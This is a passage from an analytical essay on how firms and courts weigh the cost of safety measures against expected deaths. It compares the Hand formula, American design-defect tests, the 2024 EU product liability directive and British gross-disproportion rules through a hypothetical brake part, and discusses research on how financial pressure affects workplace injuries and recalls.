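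The proposal is partly an improvement for bystanders. If three of the four people killed are pedestrians, even well-informed buyers may not pay for a $20 part. The government's method counts all four deaths and values the part at $56.80, so a firm that left it out would get no protection.

But if the part cost $60, it would fail the test and the protection would apply. The pedestrians would get no discount and have no say in the decision, and if one of them died, the family could not show the jury that the firm had expected the death. Under the stronger version of the protection, the family would also lose any claim that depended on negligence. A complete defence would eliminate the firm's expected payouts and leave the families to bear the loss. Viscusi's market argument covers only risks to people who take part in the sale, but his safe harbour would also apply to risks to everyone else.

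The protection also doesn't depend on what the firm does with the savings. A firm that told buyers about the missing $60 part and took $60 off the price would get the same protection as one that said nothing and kept $60 million. For the second firm, the protection would come close to a licence to sell the car at the old price with a danger it had measured and not mentioned. The jury would learn about the measurement only if the firm thought it would help its case.

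A narrower rule might keep the value placed on a life out of the trial but let the injured person's lawyers show how many deaths the firm expected, whom it warned and what it did with the money. That would fit the ethical claim much better, but it would bring back part of the problem Viscusi was trying to solve. If jurors punish firms mainly for knowing, as Sunstein suspects, a firm that fears juries would still have a reason not to find out how many deaths to expect.

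## What the law lets a firm weigh

Viscusi's safe harbour would change how American courts treat a firm's own risk analysis. Courts already have tests for how safe a manufacturer must make its products, and some of them closely resemble the government's calculation. If the law requires a carmaker to compare the cost of a part with the harm it prevents, the carmaker can fairly ask what is wrong with doing so. The answer depends largely on which test applies, because the tests differ over whose costs and benefits count.

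### The negligence formula

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it, and L is the size of the injury.

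On the usual economic reading, the formula compares costs and benefits to the public as a whole. L covers harm to anyone, including pedestrians, and B covers the cost of the precaution, whoever pays it. For the $50 fix, B is $50 a car and P × L is (4 ÷ 1,000,000) × $10 million = $40, so the firm is not negligent if it leaves the fix out. But the result depends on the value placed on a death, which the formula does not specify. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, P × L is $56.80 and the firm is negligent. At a typical court award of $2 million, P × L is $8, and the firm could leave out even the $20 fix without being negligent.

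This kind of arithmetic suited the barge case better than it suits most product cases. One question was whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss of its own barge because it had left the barge unattended. An owner who saves an attendant's wages in this way also bears much of the risk, whereas a carmaker that saves $50 on safety keeps the money while its customers bear the risk.

### Defective designs

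People injured by a product in the United States can also sue over a defective design, whether or not the firm was careless. Many states judge the design with a risk-utility test, which weighs its dangers against its advantages. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out an influential version in its 1998 *Restatement* of product liability law. Under this version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The commentary allows courts to consider how the alternative would affect production costs, the product's lifespan and appearance, and the range of products people can choose from. It does not let a firm argue that liability would hurt corporate earnings.

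That exclusion only stops a firm from pleading that losing the case would cut its profits. The firm can still count the $50 as a production cost, even if it would have kept the money. The $50 fix therefore probably fails this test too, which would mean the car is not defective for lacking it. The firm's position is harder in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, once an injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The $50 fix breaks even at five deaths, so a maker that could not rule out a fifth death might lose.

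A firm that wants to pass the risk-utility test has to compare risk and cost before it sells the car. Schwartz, in his article on the Pinto, noted that the law requires this comparison but also allows a jury to punish the firm for making it. Waisman quotes Schwartz's view that most of the public think it wrong for a company to sacrifice its customers' lives to cut costs and increase profits. The rules on punitive damages add to the problem because they generally require proof that the firm knew of the danger and disregarded it, and a written estimate of four deaths is strong evidence that the firm knew.

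The design test and the public belief that Schwartz describes conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different comparisons. The test compares a danger with the drawbacks of a safer product, while the belief is about weighing lives against profits. A firm could make the first comparison without the second, and the evidence that counted against Ford in *Grimshaw* concerned its savings. But even a firm that weighs costs honestly has some reason to fear a jury. Viscusi's mock jurors also punished the firm that had followed the regulator's method, though nobody had told them that it kept the money.

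### Wright's case against the formula

The law professor Richard Wright thinks there is less of a conflict because American negligence law never really adopted the formula. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003), he counted the court opinions that cited *Carroll Towing* from 1947 to July 2002.

| Court | Citations |
|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 1 |
| Federal appeal courts | 57 |
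| Federal district courts | 41 |
| US Court of Claims | 2 |
| State courts | 49 |

Courts cited Hand's test 150 times in 55 years. Of the 57 citations in the federal appeal courts, 25 came from one court, where Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two judges who favoured economic analysis of law, wrote nearly all of them. Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, and Wright finds that he never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

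Counting citations to one case is a crude measure of how often judges balance costs and risks, since they can do so without naming Hand. Wright's evidence about juries is stronger. With one very limited exception, the standard instructions for American juries do not contain Hand's test. Under those instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

Wright also argues that the formula gives the wrong answer in cases where the law is clear. Someone who watches a stranger drown is usually not liable, even if throwing a rope would have been easy. Someone who runs into danger to save a stranger is not careless merely because the risk to the rescuer was greater than the chance of success. These results make sense only if it matters who put whom at risk and for whose benefit, which the formula ignores. Wright says people generally think it unjust to impose substantial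 risks on others, without their acceptance, merely for one's own benefit, even if the gain is larger than the expected loss. He adds that courts often order firms thought to have done this to pay punitive damages. Wright treats the verdicts that Schwartz saw as conflicting with the law's own test as evidence of what the law is.

The opposing view has considerable support. According to Waisman, a later *Restatement*, on negligence, finds the balancing approach in judicial opinions in a large majority of American jurisdictions. The legal scholar Saul Levmore says the formula comes close to stating the negligence principle that dominates the law of accidents. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015), a law review essay, calls it one of modern negligence law's more important achievements, because it stopped courts from accepting an industry's customary practice as careful enough. Under the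 formula, a carmaker can't excuse leaving out a $2 part by showing that every other carmaker does the same.

Both sides could be right about the opinions, since a judge can recite a balancing test in the introduction and decide the case on other grounds, as Wright says some do. Juries give no reasons, so it is harder to know what they do. Wright claims that courts do not balance a firm's private gain against risks to others. This is therefore well supported as a description of what judges tell juries, but less certain as a description of how cases come out.

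Wright also describes what he thinks the authors of the first *Restatement*, in 1934, had in mind when they wrote of weighing risk against utility. They meant to excuse the inherent risks of a valuable activity, but only if

- the risks were not too serious
- the risks were necessary for some benefit that the people at risk, or everyone in society, wanted
- the firm had reduced them as far as it could without significantly impairing that benefit
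- the benefit significantly outweighed them

The firm's case for skipping the $50 fix is weak on this point. Nearly everyone wants the benefit of driving, but the extra risk of brake failure isn't necessary for it. The firm would have to argue that the benefit is cheap driving, which is more plausible if it has cut the price.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. A buyer who expects little of a car's brakes because of its bad reputation is still entitled to brakes that work. Anyone who suffers damage can claim, so pedestrians have the same protection as buyers. Some American courts use a similar test based on what consumers expect, as the Wisconsin court did for the latex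 gloves.

The directive lists circumstances a court must consider, including the product's design, its labelling, how people can be expected to use it and the needs of its intended users. The cost of making the product safer is not on the list. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a maker need not adopt every improvement a rival invents.

But the list is not complete. Courts must consider "all circumstances", which could still include cost. English judges have disagreed about this under the earlier European directive of 1985, which used almost the same test. In a 2001 case about infected blood, the court refused to consider whether the supplier could have avoided the infection. In a 2016 case about an artificial hip, another judge thought the ease and cost of a safer design could be relevant.

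Most of the argument over the $50 fix would be about what people are entitled to expect of brakes. They are surely entitled to expect a new car's brakes not to fail for lack of a part the maker knew about, and a court could reach that conclusion without considering the part's price. The claim would be much weaker if the missing part were an optional extra that protected people from someone else's mistake.

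Several other rules in the European Union text would affect a firm that had done the sum:

- An injured person with a plausible case can ask the court to make the firm disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. That is close to the opposite of Viscusi's safe harbour.
- The firm's liability does not fall because a third party, such as a drunk driver, was also at fault.
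- The firm can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Having discovered it and found it too expensive to fix is no defence.
- A contract cannot exclude liability, so even a buyer who signed for the $50 discount could still sue.

The directive provides for compensation rather than punishment, which limits its effect on the firm's calculation. Even if courts found the car defective and made the firm pay $2 million for each of the four deaths, the firm would still save $42 million by leaving the part out.

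Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the international law firm Reed Smith, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, out of 27 states. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, and the law applies from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. As of 4 December, Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post for small businesses.

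The new rules cover only products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the 1985 directive will govern most cars on European roads for years. Under the new rules, a maker that can still update a product's software may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This would cover some defects discovered after the sale, but not a mechanical one like GM's ignition switch.

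### Gross disproportion in Britain

British workplace safety law lets a firm consider cost but weights the comparison in favour of safety. In the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required the mine's owner to do what was "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could leave the risk in place only by showing that this burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, quotes a passage from the judgment saying that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

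The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, explains it to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE presumes that a firm will adopt a safety measure unless the firm proves that it need not. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. The rule does not require every possible precaution, and HSE accepts that some accidents will still happen.

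HSE guidance also covers what a firm may include in the sum. The costs are the extra people, equipment and money that the measure needs, and the firm has to subtract any money the measure saves it, for example on repairs. The benefits include preventing deaths, injuries and illnesses, and avoiding the evacuations and other emergency action that an accident would require. HSE counts the reduced risk to people living near a site as well as to the firm's own workers.

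Under HSE's general principles for these judgements, a firm's ability to pay is not a legitimate factor. A struggling company and a rich one therefore face the same comparison. This fits *Edwards*, where the court weighed the sacrifice against the risk, not against the owner's wealth.

No British court has said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross, and HSE has no formula for it, though some of its inspectors use rules of thumb. Its nuclear safety inspectors start from figures that HSE gave in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to three times its benefit and still be necessary. For members of the public, the multiple was two when the risk was low and ten when it was high.

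The $50 fix costs 1.25 times its benefit of $40 a car, which is below all of these multiples, so a firm under this rule would have to make it. The firm would have to spend up to $80 a car at a multiple of two and up to $400 at a multiple of ten. Discounting makes little difference. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5 percent a year but health and safety benefits by only about 1.5 percent, because people value safety more as they grow richer. If all four deaths would have happened ten years after the sale, preventing them would be worth $34.5 million today. The fix would then cost 1.45 times its benefit, still well below two.

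The value placed on preventing a death makes more difference. Official British figures have been somewhat over £2 million in recent years, about a quarter of the $10 million in the example. At $2.5 million each, preventing four deaths is worth $10 million, so the $50 million fix costs five times its benefit. A rule that requires spending up to two or three times the benefit would not require the fix, but a rule that requires up to ten times would. A multiple above one, applied to a low value, can therefore require less spending than ordinary cost-benefit analysis at the American figure. A firm that chose the more lenient part of each country's practice, combining Britain's value with America's multiple of one, would spend at most $10 a car.

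HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a firm's only argument, or as a justification for falling below established good practice. If HSE had recognised the brake part as good practice, a firm would have to fit it or show that something else worked at least as well. The part would not count as good practice just because a few cautious firms fitted it.

The rule doesn't apply to the design of every product. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and anyone else their business puts at risk. It also places general duties on the self-employed and on firms that design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. A manufacturer of delivery vans or factory machines must therefore follow the rule when it designs them. A manufacturer of family cars must follow it for the safety of its assembly line, but the design of a car for private buyers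 falls mainly under consumer law, where the test is again what people are entitled to expect.

There is a good reason for a stricter rule at work, where the employer usually pays for a machine guard and the worker gets the protection. The weighting stops the employer from treating its own expense as equal to someone else's danger. If car buyers paid for the $50 fix, by contrast, the British rule would make them spend $50 on protection worth $40 to them. Extra pay for dangerous jobs weakens the case for a stricter rule where workers know the danger and can bargain over it, but it doesn't compensate the family living next to the factory. Parts of American workplace and pollution law also go beyond cost-benefit analysis. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) describes a limit on workers' exposure to a form of chromium that causes cancer, which the regulator set at half the level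 that a cost-benefit test would have supported.

### What happened to the fifty dollars

The tests disagree about the same part in the same car.

| Test | Costs that count | The $50 fix, at $10 million a death |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Everyone's | Not required |
| American risk-utility test | Production cost and drawbacks of the safer design | Probably not required |
| Wright's reading of the 1934 *Restatement* | Costs that impair a benefit people want from the activity | Probably required |
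| European directive | None listed | Compensation probably due if the brakes fail |
| British gross disproportion | The firm's, less its savings | Required, where the rule applies |

A firm that skips the part and says it used the accepted legal standard is therefore claiming too much. Cost-benefit analysis is one of several standards, and Wright gives strong reasons to doubt that juries apply it even in the United States. The British rule also shows that the law can require firms to spend more than cost-benefit analysis would justify without requiring them to spend without limit. British firms have stayed in business since 1949 under a duty to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

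Legal liability does not prove that a firm acted wrongly by leaving out a safety part. Courts often make firms pay without blaming them, because a company can insure against an injury or spread its cost over many sales more easily than a victim can bear it. A European court that orders compensation for a brake failure does not have to find that anyone at the firm behaved badly. A firm can also win for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as when a family cannot prove what caused the crash.

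None of the five tests depends on whether the firm cut its price, which is central to the ethical claim. The Hand formula would give the same result whether a carmaker kept the $50 or gave it to buyers. Telling buyers might help the firm under the European directive, because labels and instructions affect what people are entitled to expect, but the discount itself would not. Courts may have good reasons to ignore the discount. They would find it hard to work out what a car would have cost with one more part, though the firm, which sets the price, would not. A discount to the buyer also does nothing for a passenger or a pedestrian.

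## How a firm should decide about safety spending

The firm that set the car's price knows what happened to the $50, even though a court may never ask, so it can hold itself to a stricter two-stage test than the law does. First, it makes the public comparison and adopts every safety measure that passes. Second, if a measure fails, the firm may leave it out only for a reason it could give to the people at risk, and failing the comparison is not enough of a reason by itself. Under this test, the VSL is the least a firm should be willing to spend to prevent a death.

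### The least a firm should spend

The first stage is Viscusi's advice to companies, and it applies regardless of what lawsuits would cost. A carmaker that expects to pay $2.40 per car in lawsuits should still fit a $20 part that gives $40 worth of protection.

The result depends on the number of deaths, which engineers often don't know. They should use the probability-weighted average of the possible numbers instead of the most likely one. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that leaving out the $50 part will cause four deaths and a 10% chance that it will cause thirty. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 deaths, valued at $66 million, so the part passes. This rule would have required GM's engineers, who thought a stalled Cobalt was merely inconvenient, to allow for the chance that they were wrong.

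The firm should use an up-to-date value for each death. The $50 part fails at the example's $10 million but passes at the Department of Transportation's current, higher figure, so an American carmaker using that figure would install the part without reaching the second stage. If good research supports a higher figure than the government's, as it did in 2005, the firm should use the higher one. This goes further than Viscusi's proposal for legal protection, which accepts the official figure.

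### What belongs in the sum

The firm should weigh the part's benefits against the expense of making and fitting it, whoever pays, and anything else users would lose. A stronger fuel tank might take up luggage space, and a heavier car burns more fuel. If the part makes the car so expensive that some people keep an older, less safe one, the firm should include the resulting deaths among the losses. It should not also add a price rise that only covers the cost of the part, because that would count the same money twice.

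When a firm weighs the costs and benefits of a safety measure, it should leave out its own profit, expected payouts and losses from a late launch. If a higher price sends buyers to a rival, the rival gains much of what the firm loses. A payout moves money from the firm to a bereaved family, and the calculation already counts the death at its full value. Losses from delay are harder to leave out, because some of the lost income is a real loss to the public, as when a finished factory stands idle. But most buyers will wait or buy something else. If a delay would keep people from something they need, such as a much safer car, the firm should count the harm to them, not its own lost sales.

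These exclusions are an inference, though the American *Restatement* comes close to the first by rejecting arguments about corporate earnings. Evidence from mining supports leaving lost production out of the calculation. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines during swings in world commodity prices. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, even though the mines were earning more. Gains that only added to a mine's cash lowered injuries. Stopping work to make a mine safer costs more when the ore is worth more, and a carmaker with a popular model and a launch date faces a similar temptation to put production ahead of safety.

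### If the measure fails

Four questions then decide whether the firm may leave the part out.

| Question | Answer the firm needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the saving reach the people at risk? | Yes, and it is more than the protection is worth to them | Inferred from Sunstein's Easy Cases |
| Do they know of the risk, and could they choose otherwise? | Yes | Waisman on autonomy, May on taking part in the decision |
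| Does the risk fall on bystanders? | No, unless fitting the part would seriously harm other people | Inferred from Waisman and Keating |
| Is the product less safe than the firm led buyers to expect? | No | The European directive and the Wisconsin glove case |

The rule for combining the answers is also an inference. The firm needs all four because a discount doesn't benefit a pedestrian and a warning doesn't compensate anyone.

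Instead of fitting the part to every car, a firm can sometimes sell it as an option. If the option is priced at $50, a cautious buyer who values the protection at $80 can buy it and others can decline. Sales of the option would also show what buyers want far better than miners' wages do. However, a part costs more to make and fit when only a few buyers order it, and a buyer who is tired after hours in a showroom may not take in the information about it. The firm should state the risk in numbers before the buyer agrees to a price. Even a clear notice won't help much if the firm's advertisements call the car one of the safest on the road.

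### Two fixes and a recall

The $20 fix easily passes the first stage, since it passes at any VSL above $5 million. The firm may try to recover the cost by raising the price, but it should fit the part even if it can't.

The $50 fix costs $10 more per car than its estimated safety benefit. If the danger is only to people in the car, the firm may tell buyers the part is missing and take $50 off the price, or sell the part as an option, provided that the brakes are still as good as it led people to expect. This answer is weaker for passengers, since the driver's children didn't choose the cheaper car, though parents make many such choices for them. If fear of losing sales stops the firm from telling buyers, it should fit the part, because that fear suggests buyers would not agree to go without it.

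The firm should also fit the part if the people at risk are pedestrians, though someone who cares only about the public total will reject this step. Spending still needs a limit, since at $5,000 a car, preventing the same four deaths would cost $1.25 billion per death. Britain's test of gross disproportion is one way to set a limit between those extremes.

Suppose the firm has already sold the million cars when it discovers a brake defect that will cause four more deaths. A recall costs $56 a car, the highest figure that Barra's estimate implies for GM's recall. The total is $56 million to prevent $40 million worth of harm, so the recall isn't justified by the public comparison. The firm should still repair the cars, because the owners paid for brakes that work, don't know about the danger and would get none of the money saved by skipping the recall. It should also write to the owners at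 once, without waiting for parts. At a dollar a letter, the warning costs $1 million and is worth sending if it has even a one in ten chance of preventing a death.

The firm might offer owners a choice between the repair and $100. An informed owner could accept the money for the risk to themselves, but not for the risk to pedestrians or the car's next buyer, so the firm should offer only the repair for a brake defect.

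Some recalls would still make no sense. Suppose a defect will probably kill one person among ten million owners, and each owner must drive ten miles round trip to a dealer. The owners would drive 100 million miles in total, and roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The recall could kill as many people as it saved. The firm could instead tell owners about the defect and replace the part free at the next service.

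### Profit that depends on ignorance

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) explains why a firm that may pursue profit still may not make money this way. People in a competition may do things that would otherwise be unkind. A petrol station that cuts its prices hurts the station across the street, and nobody expects the owner to ask how they would feel in their rival's place. Society permits this because other people benefit from lower prices, and because prices show what is scarce. Managers don't have to aim at those benefits, any more than a footballer has to aim at entertaining the crowd, but they may use only methods consistent with those benefits.

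Heath therefore proposes the rule "Do not exploit market failure". Markets fail mainly when one side knows more than the other, when a firm can push costs on to outsiders, or when a firm has enough market power to escape competition. Heath lists threats to safety among the costs that firms can push on to others. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour, and this caused an epidemic of lead poisoning. The practice was so common that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

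Heath distinguishes a genuine reduction in costs from an "uncompensated displacement of costs". He doesn't apply the distinction to a case like the $50 fix, but skipping that fix leaves buyers with a $40 risk, so only $10 of the saving is a genuine reduction. Heath's rule gives no reason to object if a firm tells buyers about the risk and keeps some of that $10, but a firm that also keeps the other $40 is exploiting its customers' ignorance.

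Heath also says that managers should respect the spirit of a regulation even when breaking it would be profitable. He adds that they should not oppose rules that correct market failures, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against mandatory seat belts. By the same reasoning, a carmaker should not lobby for a lower official VSL so that fewer safety rules pass.

In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) objects that Heath's approach does not suit real markets. Heath accepts part of this objection. A market is fully efficient only if it meets several conditions, and once one of them fails, meeting the others does not necessarily improve the result. For example, buyers who exaggerate small risks might react to an honest notice about a new car's risk by keeping an older and more dangerous car, so efficiency alone might favour not telling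 them. The case for telling them therefore has to rest partly on an objection that doesn't depend on efficiency, which is the customer's objection to a firm hiding a danger for its own profit.

### What financial pressure does to safety

A firm that follows this procedure relies on its own staff to count deaths and answer the questions honestly, while lenders and investors press it for money. Most research on the effects of that pressure is about injuries to workers. Heath thinks managers owe more to people inside the firm than to those they deal with in the market, so a firm that neglects its workers under pressure probably won't be more careful with its customers.

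Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces for 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them, accounting for lasting differences between workplaces. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ), the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 percent of its average. The rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day was 6.5 percent higher.

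Debt might be a sign of bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three outside events that changed companies' cash flow: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash flow, especially in companies with more debt. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. An ordinary correlation between cash and injuries disappeared once they allowed for differences between workplaces, so their case depends mainly on the evidence from debt and the three events. They also mention a smaller study by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, but that study did not measure injuries or control for lasting differences between firms.

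The pattern is similar for products. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. The researchers tested this using two industry-wide falls in cash flow that the firms had not caused. Firms with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

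Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because a firm can avoid them by hiding its defects. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, describe voluntary recalls as failures that a firm acknowledges. The possibility of hidden defects probably strengthens the finding about debt, since a firm short of money has more reason to avoid an expensive recall.

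Pressure to meet earnings targets can also affect safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group, which may have strained to reach their targets, had an injury rate roughly 12 percent higher, according to a university news report by Magelssen (2017), along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety also worsened after companies broke the conditions of a loan and came under pressure from their creditors.

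Safety still comes under pressure when a firm has plenty of customers. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* links running a car plant above full capacity to more than eight additional recalls, costing about $167 million.

These studies suggest that firms often compromise safety when money or time is short, without anyone weighing a death against profit. None shows managers using the VSL to excuse a danger. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and Cohn and Wardlaw report that investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. A firm could easily lower an estimate of four deaths to three in a bad quarter. It should therefore record its estimate early and change it only when it learns something new about the risk.

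### Who should decide

A firm could give the decision to people who gain nothing from skipping the spending. Their pay would not depend on profits or launch dates, and they could stop a sale. They would also need their own budget, since the safety staff Cohn and Wardlaw spoke to repeatedly named budget limits as an obstacle. GM's case shows that a committee can spread responsibility until nobody has any, so one named person should sign each decision. Someone from a consumer group could help judge what buyers know and would accept, which would partly answer May's complaint that nobody speaks for the people at risk. But people who never bear a cost may demand every possible safety part, so they too should make the public comparison and explain any spending beyond it.

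Another proposal is for the firm to disclose its analysis to a regulator, including the deaths it expects, the cost of preventing them, whom it has told and what it has done with the price. Viscusi's doubt about whether agencies have the staff to check such reports applies here too. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. According to *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, companies that more financial analysts follow have fewer injuries, particularly if their internal governance is weak. Analysts may improve safety by questioning companies, but they also produce the forecasts that companies strain to meet, which may do harm. The pattern may also arise because analysts prefer to follow well-run companies.

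Astvansh and colleagues found that news coverage affected managers' decisions about voluntary recalls, but only when the danger was serious. Publishing the expected risk may therefore do more than sending it to an agency. Ford sent its rollover table to the government in 1973, but that did not warn its customers. A firm could publish the number of deaths it expects while keeping the design details secret.

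The third proposal is to make executives personally liable. *The Executive-Internalization Approach to High-Risk Corporate Behavior* (Steinbuch, 2007) argues for criminal penalties when executives knowingly or recklessly sell excessively dangerous products. Executives gain from the early profits and have often left by the time shareholders pay for the harm. One of Steinbuch's examples is Guidant, whose implanted heart defibrillators occasionally short-circuited when the patient needed a shock. Some executives knew of the risk by 2002. The company made a corrected version but kept selling the old stock, and it waited three years to warn doctors and about 24,000 patients. At least seven people died. A warning would have cost almost nothing, as with GM's heavy key rings.

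Personal liability would reach the people whom a fine on the company misses, but it could make them avoid learning about dangers. Steinbuch includes recklessness, which helps, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that an executive ignored a risk nobody had written down. "Excessively dangerous" is also difficult to define. If it meant leaving out measures that pass the public comparison, an executive who silently skipped the $50 fix would have committed no crime. A narrower offence of concealing a known and serious danger would cover that executive, and the jury would not have to decide what a life is worth. Firms could also hold back part of executives' bonuses for several years, until hidden defects have had time to appear.

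### The careless rival

A manager might still object that a careful firm will lose its customers to a careless one. The best evidence for this objection is *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), which followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive, and survived for less time. Organizations with the best prospects gained most from being unsafe.

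An Oregon study found that firms that were unsafe for workers lasted longer, but it could not explain why, and it did not examine customers' safety. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), a news release about the study, says that some businesses are both safe and competitive, but that they are not the norm. Among the companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate went with a 6.1 percent fall in the firm's value. Both findings could be true because a careless company may survive for decades and still be worth less than a careful one. Still, the Oregon result is a good reason not to promise managers that safety pays.

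A single part puts a firm at only a small disadvantage. A firm that makes the $20 fix and can't raise its price loses $17.60 a car after the payouts it avoids, which is less than one percent of a $2,000 profit. A hundred such parts would cost it $1,760 a car, and it might not survive that if its rivals fitted none of them. A firm can also lose sales by being honest. If one carmaker announces that its car lacks the $50 part and another leaves it out without saying so, buyers may choose the second car because they think it is safer.

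Heath expects competition to prevent any company from following all his rules in the near term. He accepts that a rival's misconduct may reduce a manager's blame for doing the same, but he denies that it can justify the conduct. A careful firm can also ask the regulator to require every carmaker to install the $20 part, or to disclose that the $50 one is missing. Its rivals would then have the same costs, and the price could rise to cover most of the $20.
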